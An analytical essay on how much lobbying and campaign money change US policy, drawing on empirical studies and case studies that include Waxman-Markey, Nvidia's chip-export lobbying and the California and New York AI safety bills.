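Kang left environmental groups out of the model because they spent only $35 million on lobbying in those two years, equal to 6 percent of the energy sector's total, and spent much of that on other subjects. But the renewables coalition, which she included, reported only $30 million. The model in effect counts whatever the environmental groups achieved as part of each policy's initial probability, and the 20 percent that opponents cancelled covers only fights between energy industries.

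Baumgartner and colleagues followed campaigns for four years, which may be too short to see them succeed. Kang's study suggests that, at least in energy, few failed policies succeed when given a little longer. She followed 493 failed policies through the next two Congresses. Members reintroduced 170 of them, and Congress enacted two, both on preventing oil spills, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

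Like the earlier study's sample, though, hers starts with proposals that someone had already raised. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), a short account of the paper, Kang warns that banning lobbying might still change policy substantially, because some lobbying shapes which proposals Congress discusses, and the mere presence of well-equipped groups may keep other proposals off the agenda.

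### The tax holiday that returned 22,000 percent

A better-known estimate is much larger. In 2004 the American Jobs Creation Act let US companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of no more than 5.25 percent, instead of the usual corporate rate of 35 percent. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) used audited tax disclosures to calculate that firms that had lobbied for this tax holiday saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying, a return of 22,000 percent. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009), the drug company Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million to lobby for the tax break in 2003 and 2004 and gained more than $2 billion.

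The savings were real, but 22,000 percent is the return on an effort that succeeded. The calculation leaves out companies that lobbied for other tax breaks and got nothing. It also treats the whole result as due to lobbying, as if the tax holiday had no chance of passing without it. How much lobbying raised the chance of passing is unknown. If it was 10 percentage points, the expected return falls to $22 per dollar, and if it was less than about half a point, the companies would have lost money on average.

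A corporate tax bill might well have passed that year anyway. The World Trade Organization had ruled that a US export subsidy worth about $5 billion a year was illegal, and the act repealed it. Brumbaugh (2006) writes in *The 2004 Corporate Tax and FSC/ETI Bill*, a report for Congress, that the act began as a solution to that long dispute. The holiday was one of many tax cuts that members added, worth $136 billion in total according to JURIST's *American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (2004). Lobbying may well explain why the holiday was among them, but it probably doesn't explain why there was a corporate tax bill that year.

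For an individual company the figure is even less useful. About 840 companies used the holiday, and a company with foreign profits could use it without lobbying. If the other companies' lobbying was enough to win it, Eli Lilly would have saved its $2 billion anyway. The return on its own $8.52 million depends on how much that money added to the effect of everyone else's, which could be very little.

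The researchers chose this case because it was one of the few they could measure. Stephen Mazza, one of the three, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate. WFIT (2012) reported on the radio that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

### Lobbying over one climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House but not the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago.

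Economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied what that money did. They first estimated each company's stake using a prediction market, where traders bet on whether such a law would pass. When the odds moved, some share prices moved with them, and Meng and Rode used the size of those movements to calculate what each listed company stood to gain or lose. They then matched these stakes to lobbying records and fitted a contest model. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), they conclude that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than companies expecting gains, and that lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports a fall from 55 to 42 percent. An earlier version, which Rode summarises on a Chicago web page, put the average company's return above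 400 percent and the fall in the bill's chances at up to 12 points.

Thirteen points is about 240 times Kang's average. Much of the difference must come from the choice of subject, since Waxman-Markey was among the most heavily lobbied bills of its decade and most of Kang's policies were minor. The models also matter. Under Kang's equation, one opponent spending the entire $700 million would lower a 55 percent chance of passage to about 52 percent. Ten separate opponents spending $70 million each would lower it to about 42 percent, because in her equation each opponent's first dollars have more effect than its later ones. These calculations apply her estimates to sums far larger than those she studied, so the match between the second result and Meng and Rode's is a coincidence. But they show how much an estimate can depend on whether the researcher counts an industry as one player or many.

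In emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists the usual explanations for the bill's defeat, which are that the Democrats lost their filibuster-proof Senate majority after Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing. He treats lobbying as a further obstacle. He and Rode estimate that even without lobbying, the bill would have had only slightly better than even odds of passing.

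### If returns are so high, why is so little spent?

Tullock noticed in 1972 that companies give politicians very little compared with what government can do for them. In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took up the point in an article asking why there is so little money in US politics. As Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) recount the argument in *The Political Power of Firms*, a farm bill hands out many billions of dollars, while all corporate PACs together donate a few hundred million per election cycle, and many don't give the legal maximum. If donations bought the subsidies, the returns would be absurdly high and companies would give far more. The 2003 article concluded that contributions are too small to be a form of investment.

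Bombardini and Trebbi think the puzzle is smaller if we count more forms of influence. For 716 large US companies in 2015 and 2016, they added up campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, the value of employees' votes and the value of hiring former officials. The total was about 0.05 percent of revenue, with a mean of $7 million per company. That is far less than such companies spend on research or marketing, but similar to a chief executive's pay. The largest item, employees' votes, isn't spending, so the cash total is even lower. However, they had no data on anonymous political donations or public campaigns. They also couldn't observe threats, and a company that could credibly fund a challenger may get its way without paying anyone.

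A better explanation is that the last dollar spent on lobbying returns much less than the average dollar. In Kang's estimates, a supporter's first $66,000 raises a policy's odds by 0.017 percentage points, and the next $2.9 million adds only 0.033. Spending that extra money is worthwhile only if the policy is worth at least about $9 billion to the supporter. A company can therefore earn 140 percent on its lobbying budget overall and still be right not to increase it. Marginal Revolution's *The lobbyists themselves state the "Tullock paradox"* (2013) makes a similar point about defensive lobbying, that once a company has blocked a bill, it gains nothing by blocking it further.

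Kang notes that this can't be the whole answer. If clients earn more from lobbying than from ordinary investments, lobbyists could raise their fees until the difference was gone, but they haven't. She suspects that some firms can't get access to officials at any price, and that industries find it hard to organise. The tax holiday shows the second problem, since a company that expects its rivals to pay for the lobbying has a good reason not to contribute.

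In *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Ansolabehere accepts that companies gain something from politics but judges the gains to be in line with those on other investments. Kang's range is wide enough that Ansolabehere's view and the view that returns are high could both be nearly right. The low end is a 59 percent return, which is good but not scandalous for an uncertain bet, especially as the cost leaves out months of managers' time.

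### Do campaign contributions raise a company's value?

If politicians repay donors, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it has funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this with nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades, and summarise the work in the Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo*. They compared companies whose candidate barely won with companies whose candidate barely lost. Luck more or less decides very close races, so the comparison removes most of the selection effect. Share prices afterwards were essentially the same in both groups. This held for large and small firms, for Senate and governors' races, and before and after *Citizens United*. A second test, which followed betting odds during Senate campaigns, also found almost no effect.

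The study can rule out a gain of more than 0.3 percent of a company's value per winning candidate, which is $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. A PAC can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, or $10,000 for a primary and a general election together, so even a gift that returned a thousand times its cost would be too small for this test to detect. The study is good evidence that contributions don't distort company values much, but it provides little evidence about whether they are profitable. The researchers acknowledge that a small gift could still be worthwhile for the firm.

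Other evidence on share prices is split. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving and found no visible effect on the value of the affected firms. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) compared companies that had donated to the winners of close special elections with companies that had donated to the losers, and found a gap of 1.7 to 6.8 percent of the companies' value. The first study deserves more weight because it is larger. Special elections are also rare, and it is hard to believe that one new member of Congress is worth $170 million or more to a $10 billion company.

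US states regulate insurance closely and insurers give heavily to state politicians, so the industry is a good place to look for favours. *Do Campaign Contributions Buy Favorable Policies?* (Fouirnaies and Fowler, 2021) finds little sign that the industry did worse in a state after a change in the law restricted corporate giving, except possibly where voters elect the insurance commissioner. By contrast, *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, a 2026 conference paper by Wen that uses data on individual health insurers from 2002 to 2022, finds that insurers that gave more in states with a record of corruption collected higher premiums from public insurance programmes and faced less scrutiny. After the Supreme Court made corruption harder to prosecute in 2016, insurers' public premiums from those states rose by about $15 million relative to other states.

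The two findings can both be true. A company may win a contract from a rival without the industry as a whole gaining, and an average over all states could hide favours in a few. But Wen's result could arise because insurers give most where they already expect to grow, and public insurance was expanding at different speeds in different states during those years.

None of these studies is about lobbying. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (Furnas, LaPira and Brock, 2025) found surprisingly little overlap between the organisations that lobby and those that contribute, so lobbying could bring good returns even if contributions bring small returns or none.

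### When the benefit is public

Lobbying at these odds can be profitable for a company because it collects what it wins. A group that campaigns for cleaner air or safer products can't collect the benefits it wins for the public. Suppose a safety law would bring $10 billion of benefits, spread evenly over 300 million people, and a $3 million campaign would raise its chances by 0.05 percentage points, the figure for a supporter in Kang's table. The expected benefit is $5 million, so the campaign is worth running. But the law is worth about $33 to each person, so the campaign brings each person an expected benefit of less than two cents. Someone who gives $100 gets less than two cents back, and would get the same amount if others paid for the campaign.

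A donor to a public-interest group therefore gets a private return close to −100 percent whether the campaign succeeds or fails, so that return can't be used to judge the campaign. The low return also explains why these groups usually have less money than the companies they face. An industry facing a $500 million loss may have ten members who would each pay to prevent it, while there may be no one who would pay for their own sake when the public has $10 billion at stake.

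The better measure is the change in probability times the benefit to everyone affected, minus the costs that the policy imposes on others, for each dollar spent. Meng and Rode estimate that lobbying lowered Waxman-Markey's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, at an expected social cost of $60 billion, or about $4.6 billion per point. Winning back a single point would have been worth far more to the world than the $700 million that companies spent on the bill, but the advocates who did it would have earned nothing from it.

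## What lobbying money pays for

In Kang's model, lobbying spending slightly changes a proposal's odds, but the model doesn't include how this happens. Most of a lobbying budget pays for people's time, which lobbyists use to get meetings, keep up contacts, do work for legislators' offices and try to change officials' minds. Researchers have tested each of these uses, with quite different results.

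### Meetings

Donors seem to get meetings with politicians more easily than other people do, but this could be because donors mostly give to legislators who agree with them and might meet them anyway. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem by using random assignment in a real campaign by the liberal group CREDO Action.

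In the summer of 2013, CREDO wanted members of the House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It approached the offices of all 191 members of one party who had not yet done so. In each district, it first found about a dozen supporters who had given to some political campaign and would come to a meeting. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, ideology and districts. One randomly chosen office in each group got an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors", and the other two got the same email about "local constituents". The people due to attend were donors in every case, so only the label differed. The email didn't name them or say whom they had given to.

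| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff member or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The label made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, but it more than tripled the chance of meeting someone senior. The counts are small, with 12 of the 64 "donor" offices offering a meeting with a senior person, compared with 7 of the 127 others, but that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in meetings with members of Congress themselves, five compared with three, is less certain.

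The experiment doesn't show why the label worked. Offices may have hoped for a donation or feared that the money would go to an opponent. They may also have assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. Whatever the reason, a group whose members can't afford to donate can't use the label.

Getting a meeting does not guarantee a vote. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and several of them had never answered the meeting request. The House never voted on the bill. With so few cosponsors, the data can't rule out that better meetings helped a little, and Kalla and Broockman say they can conclude little about legislation from their results. A senior staff member can do more for a group than a junior one, but may still do nothing after the meeting.

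### Contacts

Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. Their clients might be paying for their knowledge of policy or for their connections, and the two are hard to separate because a good former aide has both. When a senator leaves office, however, only the connections change. A former aide who now lobbies knows as much about health policy the next day as before, but can no longer call an old boss in the Senate.

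*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left. *The Power of K Street* (2011), an earlier summary of the work, put the average loss for former congressional aides at over 20 percent, or about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Revenue fell when the politician left, with no decline beforehand, and stayed lower for at least three years. Lobbyists lost more when the politician was senior or sat on an important committee.

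This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections. It also shows that former aides keep most of their lobbying revenue after losing a connection, though they have presumably made others in the meantime. It is not direct evidence of whether the senators did what the clients wanted while in office.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared connections with expertise across the lobbying industry, using the records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When a member of Congress changed committees, connected lobbyists tended to follow the member to the new subject, but only if they were from the same party. For example, a health care lobbyist connected to a member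 who moved from a health committee to a defence one tended to start working on defence. For connected pairs, the overlap between the member's new subjects and the lobbyist's later work was 17 to 77 percent higher than average, depending on the statistical controls.

Expertise has some value too. About 17 percent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the other party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. A politician who wants accurate information has a reason to hear from specialists on both sides, because each side limits how far the other can exaggerate. But specialists from the other party made up under 8 percent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59 percent.

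Clients also appear to pay more for connections than for expertise. A lobbying report that listed a relevant specialist was worth 3 to 5 percent more than a similar report without one, while a report that listed someone with a relevant connection was worth 8 to 10 percent more. Bertrand and colleagues calculate that a useful connection is worth more than $116,000 a year to a lobbyist. Connected lobbyists may be better at their jobs in ways the data don't capture, but their income falls suddenly when a senator they are connected to leaves office, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain the difference.

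The high price of lobbyists' connections shows that they are scarce and that clients want them, but not that they change policy. Clients may have to pay for a connection just to be heard alongside everyone else who has one. The premium on connections is therefore reasonably consistent with the tiny effects of lobbying that Kang found.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists with access to legislators mostly spend their time with those who already support them, rather than trying to persuade opponents. PACs give most to these same supporters. The prices are also oddly low for a market in votes. Thomas Stratmann's research on farm bills implied that farm PACs had won votes in 1985 by giving an extra $180. Think tanks with no PAC and no mass membership routinely get into congressional offices.

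Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain these patterns with a theory in which lobbyists don't change legislators' minds at all. It starts from how a legislator's office works:

1. A legislator has to work to influence a law. Voting is easy, but someone has to draft the text, negotiate over it and find out who will support it.
2. Her time and her staff's time are limited.
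3. She cares about many issues at once, and about some more than others.
4. A lobbyist works on only a few issues, and so has time and knowledge to spare on them.

A lobbyist can give an ally's office what it lacks, such as policy analysis, a count of likely votes, a warning that a committee is about to act, or a draft speech. This help is called a legislative subsidy, and it lets the legislator make more progress toward goals she already has.

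The effect of a lobbyist's help depends on who receives it. Suppose a representative's staff works 100 hours a week and spends a tenth of them on broadband. If a broadband lobbyist takes over 10 hours of the staff's general work, the office has 110 hours to use. With unchanged priorities, it spends 11 of them on broadband, so the lobbyist's 10 hours of help add only one hour of work on broadband. The same help would add five hours in an office that spends half its time on broadband. This is why the theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, since help given to an opponent would be wasted or would even work against the lobbyist.

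Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the lobbyist's help comes only as the office does work of its own. A lobbyist can write an amendment, for example, but only a member can offer it. Suppose a lobbyist adds one hour for every hour a member's office spends on broadband. If the staff still spend 10 hours, the issue now gets 20. Because each staff hour achieves twice as much, the member may also move staff to broadband from other issues.

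When a lobbyist's help leads a member's staff to spend less time on an issue that has no lobbyist, the people who care about that issue lose out, even though the lobbyist has changed no votes and bought no favours. A researcher who looked for a change in the member's votes would find none, because the whole office is acting on her own beliefs.

The theory would also explain why Baumgartner and colleagues found that government allies predicted success better than money did. Money pays for help, but help is useful only to an official who wants the same thing as the lobbyist. A poor group with good research can also provide some of this help, so the theory predicts that it will get access even if it has nothing to offer at election time. Hall and Deardorff allow that lobbyists may try to persuade people, but they argue that the conditions for persuasion are fairly uncommon.

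#### A test on tariffs

Most of the support for the theory comes from whom lobbyists talk to. Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, looked for effects on policy itself, in US tariffs from 1989 to 2016. In their model, a district with more than its share of an industry's workers gains from a tariff on competing imports, because wages rise. A district with less than its share loses, because prices rise. The tariff that results is a weighted average of what the districts want:

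*τ* = *ω*₁*τ*₁ + *ω*₂*τ*₂ + … + *ω*_D*τ*_D

Here *τ*₁ is the tariff that suits district 1, *ω*₁ is its representative's weight, and so on for all *D* districts. If every representative carries equal weight, gains and losses cancel and the tariff is zero. Lobbying gives a representative more resources, which raises her weight.

In the model, one industry's lobbying can unexpectedly help another. Suppose a district has a steel mill and a furniture factory, and only the steel industry lobbies. Help from steel lobbyists makes the representative more effective, and she uses some of that added effectiveness on behalf of furniture. So an industry should get higher tariffs if it shares districts with other industries that lobby heavily.

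Serlin and You found this pattern using changes in district boundaries, which can put two industries under the same representative without either industry moving. A large increase (two standard deviations) in how much an industry shared its districts with such neighbours was associated with tariffs that were higher by 17 or 24 percent of the average tariff, depending on the measure. Representatives from districts whose industries ask for many small tariff exemptions also sponsored more exemptions for other industries, which is consistent with the help freeing up their time.

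Their evidence on lobbying contacts is indirect, since they inferred who had lobbied whom from lobbyists' campaign donations. Representatives of industrial districts might also work together on trade for reasons other than lobbying. But if the theory is right, comparing industries that lobby with industries that don't will understate the effect of lobbying, because those that don't also get some of the benefit. Kang's estimates could be too low for the same reason, since in her equation spending on one policy can affect only that policy.

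### Bills written by business

The subsidy should be worth most to legislators with the fewest staff. US states are a good place to test this, because some have full-time legislatures with large staffs and others have part-time members who share a secretary or have none.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies together with mostly Republican state legislators to write model bills, which the legislators can introduce in their own states. When Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied it in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, about a third of all state legislators belonged. Legislators paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. AT&T was a member, and a telecommunications deregulation law that Wisconsin passed in 2011 drew heavily on an ALEC model. ALEC offers legislators draft laws, research and expert witnesses, but no campaign money. In the early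 1990s it was answering 100 to 200 research requests from legislators each month. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings to "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

Hertel-Fernandez compared a leaked ALEC list of 231 model bills that states enacted in 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. States enacted more of the bills when their legislators spent less of their time on policy, when the legislature had less money for staff and research, and when the government was more conservative. His model predicts about 14 ALEC laws for the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two for the state whose legislators spent the most. The median state enacted three. In the ten states where he could trace individual sponsors, junior members without leadership posts were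 more likely to sponsor ALEC bills.

He also argues that legislative weakness and conservatism reinforce each other, because the predicted gap between the best- and worst-resourced legislatures is 11 laws in the most conservative state and only three in the most liberal. I would not rely on this argument.

The interaction term in his model is close to zero (0.008, with a standard error of 0.049). The gap is wider in conservative states mainly because the model multiplies effects together, so any difference looks bigger where the starting number is high. The main result on time and resources is better supported, though it comes from 49 states in a single year, and the list of laws comes from ALEC, which recruited companies by advertising its successes. Some of these laws would surely have passed in another form, since the legislators who used the bills mostly agreed with them, but a company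 that drafts the text still gets to choose the details.

### Persuasion

Lobbyists sometimes try to win over legislators who have no settled view. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, and randomly chose which legislators would receive a lobbyist's research on which bills. They then checked which legislators publicly supported the bills by cosponsoring them or, in the later experiments, by posting on Twitter.

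| Experiment | Lobbyist | Support without the research | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 16 veterans' bills | Citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2016, two college funding items | A college's own lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 2017, the same two items | The same lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 2018, student aid | Head of a trade association | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and none favours the lobbyist. In the first experiment the advocate, a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, briefed members in their offices. Other members got the same briefing from someone on the legislature's staff, and supported the bills 26.7 percent of the time.

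Camp and colleagues conclude that the information can work when it comes from someone neutral, which is plausible. An earlier experiment with the same staff member did find an effect. But the staff member had by chance been assigned two especially popular bills. Adjusting for this reduced the gain to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be luck.

In the two middle experiments, every legislator received an email asking for a supportive tweet, and the lottery decided who also received a one-page research report. The experiments therefore measured only the effect of adding the report to the request, and they found no visible effect. The last experiment left the comparison group alone, but nobody in either group tweeted.

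All four experiments also took place late, after the bills were written, and mostly left out party leaders. The college's lobbyist needed to be sure of reaching those leaders, so he could not let a lottery decide whether he contacted them. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists achieve most by working with committed allies and powerful members, and little by sending information to everyone else. The results fit that theory, but because of the late timing and the missing leaders, they don't test its main claim. The experiments are also far too small to detect changes of the size that Kang estimated, though they do rule out large effects from ordinary briefings.

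One experiment did find a large effect. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues report on a lobbying firm that randomly assigned members of a state legislature to be lobbied in the office, lobbied socially or not lobbied. Legislators in the social group publicly supported the client's policy more often than those in the other two groups. According to Camp and colleagues, the social lobbying consisted of taking legislative staff to dinner, the policy was an education budget item, and support rose by 12 percentage points.

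The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because lobbying in the office didn't work in either. The difference is the dinner, which may have worked for several reasons. A dinner guest gives the lobbyist an hour or more of attention, while an email competes with hundreds of others. People also tend to feel that they owe their host something, and a tweet is an easy way to return the favor. A social setting may also make a lobbyist seem more like a friend, whose opinion counts for more. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it measured only a public statement about one budget item, so nobody knows whether dinners change votes or budgets. It would be worth repeating before anyone relies on the 12-point result.

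### Nvidia and chip exports to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, and the US government restricts which of them Nvidia may sell to China. In its campaign over those limits in 2025 and early 2026, the company used money in nearly every way described above, and its chief executive could also talk directly to the president, which is access few lobbyists can offer.

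Nvidia reported spending well under $1 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and several million in 2025. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and the company warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Spending $5 million on lobbying would break even if it reduced the chance of a loss that size by about a tenth of a percentage point.

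Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club earlier that month, and the press then reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 chip. Within days it imposed the restriction anyway. In July Huang met Trump at the White House, and a few days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for H20 sales to China. In August Trump confirmed a deal under which the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December he said that Nvidia could sell a much more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department followed with a rule that let it consider H200 licences case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

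The order of events doesn't show that the meetings caused the change, because a meeting came before the April restriction as well, and officials had other reasons to change course. Some of Trump's advisers argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, and that it was better to keep them dependent on American technology. The July decision also came during trade talks in which the United States wanted China to release supplies of rare earth metals, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly linked the two. The revenue share gave the government a direct financial interest in the sales.

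Huang made the same argument about dependence in public, and presumably in private. If the president was already inclined to agree, Huang's role was closer to subsidy than to persuasion, since he was supplying a friendly official with arguments, technical detail and an offer to bargain over. If the president was undecided, the meetings may have mattered a great deal. Outsiders can't tell which was the case, and there is no equivalent company without a White House invitation to compare with Nvidia.

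Winning the decision also didn't guarantee sales. After the July reversal, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few. US policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed direction repeatedly between April 2025 and January 2026, and when a single official can loosen a licensing policy, that official or a successor can reverse the change.

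## Blocking a law and passing one

One official can reverse a licensing decision like those on Nvidia's chips, but passing a law requires many people to agree. In Congress a bill normally needs a committee's approval and a floor vote in one chamber, the same two steps in the other, a final vote on an agreed text, and the president's signature. The Senate usually also needs 60 of its 100 members to vote to end debate. Opponents can block a bill by winning at any one of these seven points.

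### Why blocking costs less

If a bill has an 80 percent chance of surviving each of the seven points, its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. An opponent who lobbies one committee and cuts the bill's chance there to 40 percent halves its overall chance, to about 10 percent. A supporter who makes the same committee's approval certain raises the overall chance only to 26 percent. Supporters could double the overall chance by raising the bill's chance to about 88 percent at all seven points, but they would have to lobby seven different sets of people.

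Opponents can also choose where to try to block a bill, and they may not need anyone to vote against it. A committee chair or party leader can stop the bill by leaving it off the schedule, and then no member has to explain a vote to constituents.

Supporters can reintroduce a failed bill. If it had the same 21 percent chance in each of five successive Congresses, it would have a 69 percent chance of passing at least once, and its opponents would have to pay for five campaigns. Real bills do much worse. Of the 170 failed energy policies that members reintroduced in Kang's study, Congress enacted two. But once a bill passes, anyone who wants to repeal it faces the same seven points.

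Supporters can also attach a proposal to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. This largely shifts the burden to opponents, because the proposal will become law unless they get it removed.

### Positions on every bill in three states

Congress doesn't require lobbyists to report which side of a bill they are on, but Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin do. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) used those states' records to link groups' positions to what happened to the bills. They note that researchers rarely analyse everything a legislature considers.

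Lobbying predicted what happened to bills in these states, especially when groups lobbied against a bill. Butler and Miller tested whether lobbyists win by gaining votes or by influencing the schedule. They found no effect of lobbying on the votes of members of the committee handling a bill, but lobbyists' positions strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. The lack of an effect on votes agrees with the field experiments by Camp and colleagues, in which lobbyists' research won no extra support from legislators.

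These are correlations. Groups may oppose bills that legislators dislike for the same reasons, which would make opposition look more powerful than it is. But nobody needs to lobby against a bill that is sure to fail, so the bills that attract opposition should have better prospects to begin with, which would make opposition look less powerful than it is. Groups also have good reason to back bills that are already moving, which would make support look more powerful than it is, so the finding on opposition is more convincing than the finding on support. The records show who took a position but not how much they spent, so they provide little evidence on whether a richer opponent blocks more bills than a poor one.

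### The antitrust bill that never got a vote

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. Google, for example, might have had to stop ranking its own services above competitors that better matched a search. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in October 2021. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in January 2022 by 16 votes to 6, with five Republicans in favour. A House committee had already approved a similar bill.

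By September 2022, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying on all subjects since the start of 2021, according to press counts. Opponents of the bill had spent roughly $36 million on advertising, while its supporters had spent well under $1 million. The opponents' advertisements warned that the bill would break services people liked, such as Amazon's fast free delivery.

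Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, controlled the Senate's schedule and didn't bring the bill to a vote before the Congress ended. He reportedly doubted that it had 60 votes, though its sponsors said it did. Several Democratic senators also worried that platforms would be sued for removing hateful posts, and asked for changes.

The companies' money may well have contributed to this. Advertising in states with close Senate races makes a vote riskier for the senators running there, and a majority leader tries to protect them. But Schumer had other reasons to hold back, and bills that need 60 votes in an election year often fail even without $130 million in spending against them. The spending was still a sensible bet. The four companies were together worth around $5 trillion at the time. If the law would have cut their combined value by 1 percent, the campaign broke even by lowering the bill's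 chances of passing by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Congress did pass two smaller antitrust measures that December as part of a large spending bill. One raised the fees for reviewing large mergers, and the other helped state attorneys general keep their cases in the courts they choose.

### AI safety bills in California and New York

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut a model down. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats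 in Congress. Anthropic, another AI developer, asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Each side's spending on the bill is unknown because California's lobbying reports list the bills a client worked on but give one total for all of them. Federal and New York reports also don't break down spending by bill.

The opponents won several concessions before the final vote. In August 2024 an Assembly committee removed from the bill a new state agency to oversee developers, dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had requested some of these changes. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes this approach as constructive lobbying, in which a group that dislikes a bill offers help and support in exchange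 for changes to it. This can work better than outright opposition because legislators worry less about the lobbyist's motives and are more willing to believe the lobbyist's information.

Both chambers passed the weakened bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it should have regulated models by how people use them rather than by their size and cost. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it hadn't overridden any governor in more than forty years. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the same weeks, so he didn't oppose all regulation of the industry. The companies' lobbying, Pelosi's letter and his own view of the bill were all reasons for a veto, and nobody outside his office can tell which of them mattered.

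Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend an approach. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which followed their advice and relied mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits late in the process. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

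New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, almost unanimously in the Senate. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and assemblyman Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending by AI industry donors. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December. Headlines in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described her as trying to turn it into a version of California's SB 53. She signed it later that month on condition that legislators amend it, as New York governors often do.

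| Version | Bans releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 (signed) | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations |
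| RAISE Act, with Hochul's amendments | No | 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

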